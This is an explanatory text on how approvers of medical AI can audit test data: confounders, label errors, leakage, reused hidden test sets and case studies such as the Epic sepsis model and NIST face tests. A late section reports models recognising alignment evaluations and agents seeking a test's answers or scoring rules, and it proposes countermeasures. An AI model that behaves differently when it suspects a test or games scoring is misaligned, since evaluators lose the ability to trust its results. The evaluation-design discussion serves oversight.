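A coverage table that doesn't separate diseased from healthy cases can look full and still hide a serious confounder, a feature that goes along with the diagnosis in the data without being a sign of the disease. In a dataset where one camera took all the pictures of diseased eyes, for example, the camera is a confounder. Rulers in photographs of moles are a documented case, because dermatologists often put a ruler beside a mole that worries them. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) reported in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that their model was more likely to call a mole malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

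Suppose a test set has photographs of 100 melanomas, 90 of them with a ruler in the frame, and 900 harmless moles, 90 of them with a ruler. A model that labels every photograph with a ruler as melanoma would score 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a clinic that never uses rulers, it would miss every melanoma. If the training and test sets came from a random split of one collection, both would contain the same pattern, and testing would not reveal the problem.

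A model that treats a ruler as a sign of melanoma would misclassify all 10 melanomas without a ruler and all 90 harmless moles with one, so the flaw becomes obvious if the approver checks those two groups separately. An approver should therefore count how often each attribute appears in diseased and in healthy cases, and ask for more examples of any rare combination.

Another approach is to change only the suspected feature. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network for Melanoma Recognition* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test of the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin. A commercial model correctly classified 84% of 107 harmless moles when there was no ink beside them, but only 46% of the same moles when there was.

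Both approaches require someone to suspect the feature first. Few hospitals record whether a photograph includes a ruler, and EASA notes that listing every possible background in a set of images is impossible. Test data from other hospitals can help because their staff may have different habits, although an approver can't assume they do.

### Four failures

Early in the pandemic, researchers built hundreds of models to detect COVID-19 from chest scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed them in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning...*. None of the 62 studies that passed their quality screening had produced a model fit for clinical use.

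Some researchers had taken their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a public collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model could score well on such data by distinguishing adults from children. A table of age against diagnosis would have easily revealed the problem, since it would have shown no children with COVID-19 and few or no adults without it. The main obstacle would have been that people had copied and combined public collections without keeping patients' ages. Some of the merged collections also contained the same images more than once, which such a table would not reveal.

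Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, sold a model to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert level studied, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

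Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters, but they came from only three health systems and dated from 2013 to 2015. The Michigan test covered 2018 and 2019. An approver would have had good reason to ask whether three health systems could represent hundreds of hospitals, and whether the data were too old. SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from a British network of safety engineers, lists timeliness among the properties that data can lose, and notes that data timely enough for one use may not be for another.

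Those questions could have led to a test in more hospitals, which would probably have exposed the problem. The coverage table alone would not have been enough to predict such a large drop. Epic had also used a different definition of sepsis from the one in the Michigan study, and reviewers cannot tell from patient counts whether the recorded answers are right.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier path, so it could not predict where she was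 going.

A coverage table with rows for pedestrians outside crossings, people pushing bicycles and darkness might have led somebody to ask what the software did in each case. But more photographs would not have fixed the problem, because Uber's engineers had not designed the system to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid false alarms. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management. The fault was mainly in the system's design and supervision, and a data approver could reasonably have approved the dataset.

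In September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of it. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that Waymo taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses since the school year began, including several after the company said it had updated the software. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles.

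Waymo said that the Atlanta bus was partly blocking the driveway the taxi was leaving, and that the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from there. A table that counted only "stopped school buses" could have listed many examples without including any seen from that angle. Waymo may also have had plenty of such examples, and the fault may have been in how the software decided to proceed, since the taxi did stop at first. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, but an approver with access to the data could start by counting the buses seen from that angle.

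## Checking the labels

The company in the specimen file counted 118 test patients with disease needing referral. That number, and any sensitivity calculated from it, depends on the ophthalmologists having graded the patients correctly. An approver can read the grading instructions and check the graders' qualifications. But checking whether the labels are right requires somebody else to label the same patients, preferably with better information.

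### China's retinal test set

A Chinese government laboratory, the National Institutes for Food and Drug Control, built its own labelled test set to compare retinal software from different companies on the same images. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) report in *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset* that 11 hospitals in 10 provinces supplied 6,327 photographs, taken with more than 13 camera models. The institute refused filtered, cropped or brightened images.

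Graders sorted the photographs into seven classes: no retinopathy, four stages of retinopathy (mild, moderate, severe and proliferative), other eye diseases, and photographs too poor to grade. Patients with moderate or worse retinopathy need a referral.

The institute recruited ophthalmologists with at least five years' experience and set them an exam of 100 or 120 photographs (the paper gives both figures). Of the 47 who took it, 15 reached the pass mark of 80%, and the best scored 87%.

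Those 15 worked in five teams of three, and each member graded the team's photographs without seeing the others' answers. All three agreed on 3,694 photographs, two agreed on 2,356, and all three differed on 277. Three senior graders, certified by Britain's National Health Service, then regraded the disputed photographs independently and settled their remaining differences by discussion. They also checked 369 of the unanimously graded photographs.

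The senior graders often overruled the majority. The final label followed the majority of a divided team for 16% of all photographs and a minority opinion for 27%. Even after allowing for the photographs on which all three graders differed, majority voting would have produced different labels for roughly a fifth of the set. The unanimous photographs needed checking too, because three graders can make the same mistake, but the paper doesn't report how many of those 369 labels the senior graders changed.

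The hospitals had sent their own labels with the photographs, and these matched the final labels only 61.64% of the time. Some of those matches would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The hospitals' labels had a kappa of 0.52 against the final labels, which implies that about 20% would have matched by chance. Agreement among the 15 selected graders was 0.75 on a version of kappa for larger groups.

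The 61.64% figure overstates the effect on referrals. A hospital that labelled severe disease as proliferative chose the wrong class but would still have sent the patient to a specialist. Wang and colleagues don't report how many errors would have changed the referral. Still, an approver should not assume that a label is reliable because it came from a hospital. One to three people had labelled each hospital's photographs, and some hospitals used graduate students. Even the 15 graders who passed the exam matched the final labels only 83% of the time on average, so one optometrist per training photograph, as in the specimen file, may not be enough.

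### Five products, one test

The institute ran five algorithms from different developers on the finished set. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which each algorithm made the right referral decision.

| Photographs | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Referral needed (2,237)** | 86 | 81 | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Moderate retinopathy (1,118) | 75 | 65 | 68 | 64 | 75 |
| Severe retinopathy (579) | 98 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
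| Proliferative retinopathy (540) | 96 | 97 | 98 | 95 | 93 |
| **No referral needed (4,090)** | 88 | 82 | 89 | 80 | 73 |
| No retinopathy (873) | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| Mild retinopathy (262) | 56 | 96 | 91 | 89 | 89 |
| Other eye disease (2,600) | 89 | 80 | 89 | 76 | 64 |
| Too poor to grade (355) | 81 | 44 | 64 | 55 | 74 |

All five were weak on moderate retinopathy, missing between 25% and 36% of cases. Moderate is the earliest stage that needs a referral, so a patient whose moderate disease is classified as mild won't get the referral they need. Telling the two stages apart can depend on whether a red dot is a tiny bulge in a blood vessel or a small bleed. People find this hard too, so some of the apparent misses may be errors in the labels. The paper doesn't report how often the graders agreed on each stage, which would help show how many.

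Algorithm E has the lowest specificity, at 73%, but 84% of its false alarms came from photographs of other eye diseases. The institute counted those photographs, and those too poor in quality to grade, as not needing a referral. If we leave both groups out, E's specificity is 92%, compared with 89% for A. A clinic might be happy for software to refer a patient with suspected glaucoma, in which case some of E's false alarms would be useful referrals.

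The specimen company could learn little about village clinics from the set. No photographs came from primary clinics, 71% came from large specialised hospitals, and few were taken with handheld cameras. Only 14% showed eyes with no disease. The graders used the same flat photographs as the software, so both could miss a disease that only a scan of the retina's thickness would reveal.

### How label errors change a score

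Suppose a company tests a model with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. The graders get 10% of the labels wrong at random.

| Patients | Labelled diseased | Labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with the disease | 180 | 20 |
| 800 without it | 80 | 720 |

The model flags 171 of the 180 patients whom the graders correctly labelled as diseased and 4 of the 80 healthy patients whom they mislabelled as diseased. That makes 175 of the 260 patients labelled diseased, so its sensitivity appears to be about 67%. Of the 740 patients labelled healthy, it clears 684 who are healthy and 1 who is diseased, so its specificity appears to be about 93%.

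Sensitivity falls much further because healthy patients outnumber diseased ones. A 10% error rate puts 80 healthy people in the diseased group, and the model loses marks for correctly clearing 76 of them. For a disease prevalence *π*, a label error rate *e*, a true sensitivity *Se* and a true specificity *Sp*:

apparent sensitivity = [π(1 − e)Se + (1 − π)e(1 − Sp)] ÷ [π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e]

If only 5% of patients have the disease, the same model appears to have a sensitivity of 34%. Even a perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity of only 69% on the original 1,000 patients, so an approver who required 85% would reject it.

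This calculation assumes the errors are independent, meaning that the graders are no more likely to mislabel a patient the model gets wrong than one it gets right. Errors that the model and graders share raise the model's measured scores instead. Suppose a second model makes exactly the same mistakes as the graders in the table. Its true sensitivity and specificity are 90%, but it would score 100% on both, and the test would rank it far above the first model, which is more accurate.

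A model can learn the errors that graders make consistently, but not their random ones. If the same graders label the training and test sets and routinely overlook small bleeds near the edge of a photograph, the model will learn to overlook those bleeds too, and the test will score its misses as correct. Something similar probably raised IDx-DR's laboratory score.

The training and test labels will share some errors but not others, so an approver can't tell from the label error rate alone whether a model's score is too high or too low. Using different graders for the test set helps, but they may still miss the same things if they look at the same pictures. Giving them better information, such as a wider photograph, a thickness scan or the patient's diagnosis a year later, helps more.

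### When experts disagree

For some tasks, researchers cannot easily check the labels against a better test. The High-Throughput Truthing project, led by the FDA, is building a test set for software that estimates how densely immune cells fill the tissue around a breast tumour. In triple-negative breast cancer, a form with fewer treatment options, a high density is associated with better survival. Pathologists usually estimate the density by eye. Laboratory methods can identify the cells more directly, but they cost more and use up tissue.

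*Pilot study to evaluate tools to collect pathologist annotations* (Elfer, Dudgeon and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial run with 64 slides, one per patient. A pathologist chose 10 small regions on each slide, and 29 pathologists made 7,373 assessments of these 640 regions.

Two pathologists assessed every region on the same digital platform. One rejected 92 regions as impossible to assess and the other rejected 189, with 89 in common. Both estimated the density of 448 regions. Their typical (root-mean-square) difference grew with density, from about 5 percentage points for regions averaging 10% or less to 14 points for those between 11% and 40%, and 26 points for those above 40%. The last figure is rough because it comes from only 36 regions. But with a gap of 26 points, one pathologist could put a region at 30% and the other at 56%, on different sides of a boundary that researchers use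 to predict how patients will do.

Some of this disagreement was avoidable. The project offered about 90 minutes of training but didn't require anyone to complete it, and had no record of who did. Six of the 29 pathologists gave no information about their experience.

*High Throughput Truthing (HTT) of Pathologist Annotations as a Reference Standard* (Elfer, Dudgeon and Gallas, 2021), an earlier plan for the project, proposed comparing the model's differences from the pathologists with the pathologists' differences from each other. If two pathologists typically differ by 14 points and the model differs from each of them by about the same amount, it agrees with them roughly as well as another pathologist would. This avoids treating one pathologist's estimate as the truth. But careless pathologists make the test easier to pass, so an approver should check how well the pathologists were trained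 before accepting their disagreement as the standard.

Pathologists now have to pass a proficiency test before joining the project's main study, and the FDA sets the pass mark at the lowest agreement observed between its experts. The FDA launched that study in June 2023 with 400 regions from 40 slides. In the pilot, 61% of assessments put the density at 10% or less, which left few difficult regions to learn from. *Prioritizing cases from a multi-institutional cohort for a dataset of pathologist annotations* describes a ranking method that gives the final set a more even spread of densities and keeps patients from less common groups.

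The project originally aimed to have the FDA qualify the test set as a Medical Device Development Tool. Once a tool is qualified, the FDA will accept it for a stated use without asking companies to prove its suitability again. Qualifying a test set would therefore be close to approving a dataset.

It is unclear whether this is still the plan. The FDA says on the project's website that it is pursuing qualification. But in May 2026 it released the pilot data as a "regulatory science tool" for people developing statistical methods, and warned that the labels were highly variable. The agency intends to release the final set in the same way, and its announcement doesn't mention qualification. The FDA tells companies in its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* that it has not qualified these tools or evaluated whether they suit any specific use. Five years after the pilot ended, the project has not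 produced a qualified test set.

### Accurate labels for the wrong thing

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for patients with the greatest medical needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

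Costs are easy to record accurately, and the algorithm predicted them about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their illnesses justified. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

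To find the problem, an approver would have had to notice that the developer recorded cost when the intended use called for medical need, and then compare the scores with another measure of need, such as the number of chronic conditions, in each group of patients. A second person checking the labels would have found the same dollar amounts, and testing the model on more patients would not have helped as long as the test still measured cost. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to train the algorithm on a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

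A company could easily make the same mistake with retinal photographs. It might label patients by whether the hospital had referred them to a specialist, since that information is already in the records. But a patient who lived too far away to attend might never have been referred, and software trained on those labels could learn to classify patients like her as not needing a specialist.

### Wrong answers in AI benchmarks

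Developers of general-purpose models often test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers, and these answers can be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across 10 widely used test sets. They used software to flag suspicious labels, then paid people to check them. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce systematic labeling errors, so models sometimes scored higher because they had learned these errors.

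Harder questions have brought higher rates of wrong recorded answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, describes Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. The organisers wanted questions that leading models got wrong. This favours questions whose recorded answers are wrong, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong.

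Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* says that the exam's organisers settled on the 2,500 questions in April 2025, after removing errors that the public had reported through a reward scheme. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, later concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions still had answers that conflicted with published research. The organisers' own check put the figure at about 18%. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

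*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the worked explanation, which isn't scored. Models scored roughly 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The researchers work for Alibaba, which develops models tested on this benchmark, and they used AI models' answers as one source of evidence about which questions were wrong. Human experts made the final decisions, but an approver would still want someone with no model being tested to repeat the work.

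Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited six physics benchmarks. It examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and concluded that the model was at fault in only 8. The question or recorded answer was defective in 86, and the grading was wrong in the other 4. On another benchmark, PHYBench, the main problem was the scoring program. For example, it gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the recorded answer was √6P/18, which is equal. Across four of the benchmarks, two reviewers examined 196 of the questions and disagreed about the source of the error in 56, so a third reviewer had to decide. The reviewers had also seen an AI-generated assessment of each question, which may have influenced them.

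When a model is as good as the people who wrote the answers, a disagreement may well mean that the recorded answer is wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When consulted, the physicists who had supplied the problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each such case the model's answer matched the corrected one. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

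Checking only the answers that a model appears to get wrong biases the corrected score in the model's favour. Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 defective questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. But they had not audited the 104 questions that the model appeared to answer correctly. If the model and the benchmark shared a wrong answer to any of those, the question stayed in and counted as correct.

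An approver can avoid this by also checking a sample of the cases where the model and the labels agree. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 patients. The approver could have specialists regrade all 100 disagreements and a random 200 of the agreements, without telling them which were which. If the specialists find 6 errors among those 200, there are probably about 27 among the 900. A company that rechecked only the disagreements would miss all of these errors and count the model as correct in each case.

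## Keeping test data independent and secret

Even a perfectly labeled test set will overstate a model's accuracy if the model was trained on the test data or its developers saw them beforehand. An approver therefore has to check for overlap between the training and test sets, then keep the test data secret so that they stay useful for the next test.

### How common leakage is

Leakage is common in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) compiles reviews that found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One review on the list found problems in 39 of 50 radiology papers, and another found them in 156 of 171 law papers.

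The list covers only fields where somebody looked for leakage, so it doesn't give an overall rate. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the two researchers suspect the true number is far higher. But they define leakage broadly, including test sets that don't resemble the population of interest, a problem that an approver would look for with a coverage table.

Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected the leakage in four papers on predicting civil wars. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which passed information between them. After the corrections, the complex models did no better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so an approver needs the data and code as well as the written file.

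### Looking for overlap

The simplest leak is the same photograph appearing in both the training and test sets. A program can find identical files by computing a short digital fingerprint for each one and looking for matches. But cropping a picture or saving it in another format changes the fingerprint, so the approver also needs software that measures how alike two pictures look, and a person to check the closest pairs. Finding these pairs is easier with retinal photographs than with most images, because the pattern of blood vessels differs from eye to eye. Software can often match two pictures of the same eye taken years apart.

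Matching blood vessels won't link a patient's left eye to her right eye. The approver needs patient records for that, but a hospital and a village clinic will probably have given the same patient different numbers. Both could run her name and date of birth through the same secret scrambling function. The approver could then compare the resulting codes without learning who she is, though misspelt names would hide some matches.

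A model can also score higher on a test if it trained on other patients from the same hospital, because it has learned that hospital's cameras and practices. The approver can compare the lists of training and test sites and ask whether any test clinics send patients to a training hospital. If some sites appear on both lists, the company can retrain the model without one hospital's data, test it on that hospital, and repeat this for the others. A large drop in the score would suggest that the model relies on features specific to the hospitals it trained on.

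Some leaks occur even when the training and test sets don't overlap. Doctors treat advanced retinopathy with lasers, which leave scars on the retina. If the test set includes treated patients, a model can score well by recognising the scars, even though the company is selling the software for undiagnosed people. The approver can remove the treated patients and see whether the score falls. To catch mistakes like the one in the civil war paper, the approver would have to rerun the company's code from the original files and confirm that it separates the training and test sets before any other processing.

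### Test questions on the web

General-purpose models learn from enormous amounts of text and images, much of it from the web, so any public test set may be in their training data. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and three other models on Messidor-2, a public set of retinal photographs. GPT-4o's chance of ranking a random patient with diabetic eye disease above a random patient without it was 0.83, compared with an estimated 0.94 for retina specialists.

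The researchers warn that the models may well have been trained on these photographs and their labels, some of which are on Kaggle, so the scores are best read as upper limits. The scores are still informative, because leakage usually raises a score and GPT-4o did poorly anyway. If it had matched the specialists, nobody could have told whether it could read retinal photographs or had memorised these ones.

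The study also has a small leak of its own. Given background information about the task, GPT-4o detected 57% of cases at its ordinary setting. The researchers then used the test photographs to choose a more cautious setting, and reported a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 63% on the same photographs. They followed a rule they had fixed in advance, but a fair test of the new setting would need new patients. Hunt and colleagues call for test sets with controlled access, and say that such studies often cost tens of millions of dollars. Abràmoff founded the company behind IDx-DR, which has already paid for such a study and would benefit if its rivals had to do the same.

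Developers rarely let outsiders search their training data, but outsiders can ask a model questions it could answer only from memory. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems in which a model has to fix a reported bug in a public software project. The researchers gave models the bug report without the project's files and asked which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Some bug reports make the file easy to guess, which helps to explain the 53%, but the gap suggests that the models had memorised parts of the benchmark's projects.

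In February 2026, OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too. The company had found that leading models could reproduce some of the recorded fixes from memory and many of the problems had faulty tests. An approver who had relied on those scores would have had to retest the models on unpublished problems.

### Why a secret test wears out

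Secrecy helps less if developers can keep retaking the test. Imagine 100 models that answer yes-or-no questions at random. On average they score 50%, but some are lucky. With *n* questions, the standard deviation of a random guesser's score is 50%/√n, and the luckiest of 100 guessers will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

expected best score ≈ 50% + 2.5 × 50%/√n

That is about 54% on 1,000 questions and 59% on 200. If a developer reported only the best score, the model would seem to have learned something.

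Tests of medical software are often small enough for reusing test data to matter. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* (Yuba and Iwasaki, 2022) lists 45 AI devices that the FDA had authorised for finding or diagnosing disease. More than half were tested on between 175 and 500 cases, and 42 of the 45 were tested on existing data. One device, which looks for bleeding in the brain, went back to the FDA after its maker replaced the algorithm. Its sensitivity had risen from 92% to 97%. Both tests used 360 images, and an approver would want to know whether the second test reused the images from the first.

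The village-clinic software has a similar problem, because its sensitivity is measured on only 118 diseased patients. Suppose the approver passes any software that detects at least 85% of them. Software with a true sensitivity of 82% has a little less than a one in five chance of passing. If the company submits ten such versions and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is almost nine in ten. Real versions would tend to miss the same patients, so the risk would be lower, but still higher than for a single attempt.

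A developer who sees exact scores can combine models to get a higher test score than the luckiest one. With the same 100 random guessers, the developer could reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50%, then combine all 100 by majority vote. The combined model would score about 60% on the 1,000 questions and 71% on the 200, but still 50% on new questions. This works without the developer seeing any questions, as long as each model always gives the same arbitrary answer to the same question. Few companies would do this on purpose, but a team that keeps every change that raises its test score and drops every change that lowers it is doing something similar.

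Companies pick their best attempts to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The site let companies choose which results to publish.

Evidence also suggests that a reused test can wear out more slowly than the arithmetic implies. ImageNet is a public collection of labelled photographs that researchers had reused as a test for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set in the same way for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that reuse was not the main cause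 of the drop. However, ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 photographs, so luck affects its scores much less than it would in a test of 118 patients. A correct ranking would also not be enough for an approver with a fixed pass mark, because the decision depends on the score itself.

### Making a test last longer

The easiest remedy is to limit how often each company can submit. The approver also has to stop companies from getting extra attempts by applying through subsidiaries.

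The approver can also tell developers less. Suppose it allows ten attempts and answers only "pass" or "fail". A company that has failed every time has learned very little about the hidden patients, and the chance that bad software passes in ten attempts is at most ten times the chance in one. The approver can offset this by raising the pass mark. To limit the chance of passing software with a true sensitivity of 85% to about 5%, it would have to require the software to detect about 91% of the 118 patients if the company had one attempt, and about 94% if it had ten. That is a fairly small increase for nine more attempts, although good software would fail more often.

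Blum and Hardt proposed a method for public leaderboards in *The Ladder* (2015). The organiser chooses a step, such as one percentage point, and publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise the developer sees the old score again. This defeats the trick with the 100 guessers, because the developer can no longer tell which of them scored slightly above 50%. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the published scores then grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The bound they proved is too loose to be much use for a test of 1,000 questions, although the method may work better in practice.

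*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that compares the developer's score on the training set with the score on the hidden set. If the two are close, the developer gets only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they are far apart, the developer gets the hidden score with random noise added. The organiser can give out only a fixed number of these noisy scores before having to replace the hidden data.

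Vague feedback makes it hard for honest companies to improve their software, because a company that hears only "fail" doesn't know whether the software failed on cloudy lenses, bright rooms or something else. One solution is to keep a second hidden test set for diagnosis, give detailed results on it, and accept that it will quickly lose its value as those results reveal what it contains.

Secrecy also makes wrong labels harder to find. Outsiders found the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. If a hidden retinal test has bad labels, only the custodian can discover them, so the approver should have independent specialists regrade the data before the first test. The custodian could publish cases as it retires them, which would let outsiders check its past work.

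Eventually the approver needs fresh cases. For the village clinics, that means photographing about 1,300 more people to find another 118 with the disease, and paying ophthalmologists to grade the photographs. It makes sense to replace part of the set each year and compare each model's scores on the old and new cases. If a model does much better on the old cases, they may have leaked or become less reliable through repeated use, although the new patients may also be harder to diagnose.

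### NIST's face-recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run hidden tests of face-recognition software for years. A 2019 NIST report describes a main set of 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people, with smaller sets of webcam pictures, side views, and press and amateur photographs. Developers never receive the images. They send NIST compiled software, which the agency runs on its own computers.

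*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the rules of the test. A developer must sign an agreement, write from an organisation's email address and have a "non-trivial web presence". NIST supplies no training images, and the software must not adapt to the pictures it sees during the test. If the software tries to connect to a server or open a file without permission, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

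Developers can submit once every four months, partly to limit how quickly they can tune their software to the test data. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page last updated in April 2025, still lists this limit for its main tests. A one-to-one test checks whether two photographs show the same person, and a one-to-many test searches for a person in a large collection. According to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026), new participants now have to reach a minimum accuracy on the one-to-one test before they can enter the one-to-many test.

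NIST gives detailed feedback. It publishes error rates for whole datasets, groups of people and types of image, next to the developer's name. It can do this because its datasets are so large. On a test of a million yes-or-no questions, the luckiest of 100 random guessers would score only about 50.1%. Luck has a larger effect on results for a small group of people.

When NIST obtains a new collection of photographs, it normally runs each developer's two most recent algorithms on it. NIST's FAQs give no timetable for replacing old images. NIST doesn't examine training data, so it might not know if a developer had trained on some of the test photographs, perhaps obtained from a police customer. A dataset approver could require the developer to submit digital fingerprints of its training images, then compare them with those of the hidden test images.

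### The hidden part of a medical image collection

Three American professional societies in radiology and medical physics set up the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) in August 2020 to collect scans for COVID-19 research. MIDRC makes about 80% of its data public and keeps the rest secret for testing. Its January 2023 update, *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center*, reported that the secret portion contained about 20,000 imaging studies.

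*Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the centre chooses which data to hide from each new batch. The centre first puts new scans from patients already in the collection in the same set as their old ones, so that no patient appears in both the hidden set and the rest. It then groups the remaining patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, and randomly hides about a fifth of each group.

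The researchers tried this 2,000 times on a sample of 5,000 patients, leaving out the hospital. It balanced most characteristics better than a simple random split, but did no better for the rarest groups, such as the 17 patients recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native. The characteristics had 9,072 possible combinations for only 5,000 patients, so many groups were empty or too small to divide.

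To request a test, a developer submits a finished algorithm with a specific task and intended population. MIDRC runs the algorithm on a matching sample of hidden cases and returns only summary results. Slides from MIDRC show one report going to the developer and another to the FDA. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* describes a public competition that worked in a similar way. Entrants submitted their software in sealed packages and got feedback on one hidden set, and the organisers used a different hidden set for the final test. This let entrants improve their software without repeatedly testing it on the data that decided the result.

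New batches keep the test data useful for longer, but samples drawn from the same collection will overlap. If MIDRC drew 1,000 studies at random from 20,000 for each test, any two tests would share about 50. If only 2,000 studies suited a particular task, two tests would share about 500, and a company that tested repeatedly could gradually tune its software to those studies.

A drawback of MIDRC's method is that it divides each hospital's patients between the public and hidden parts, so a model trained on the public part is tested on patients from the same hospitals. A good score would show that the model had not simply memorised its training patients, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the model would perform in a new hospital. An approver could ask MIDRC to test only on hospitals whose data the developer had not used, or it could collect cases elsewhere. China's laboratory test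 set for retinal software and the assurance laboratories proposed for health AI would need similar rules about sites and repeat attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can recognise a test without having seen the questions. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases.

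This makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although it doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. New secret questions won't help if they look as artificial as the old ones. An approver could build tests from records of real use, since these tests are harder to tell from ordinary work, and compare the results with the model's behaviour after release.

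Software that only classifies retinal photographs doesn't reason about where they came from, but a dishonest company could program it to behave differently in a test. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, which reduced their emissions when they detected laboratory conditions. The approver can make this harder by removing dates, hospital names and other identifying details from the test files, and by running some tests in ordinary clinics without telling the company which ones.

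Models that can use a computer might also search for the answers or the scoring rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied one such case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. An approver testing such a model should keep the answers and the scoring program on a separate machine that the model cannot reach, and collect its responses before scoring begins.

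## Inspecting very large training sets

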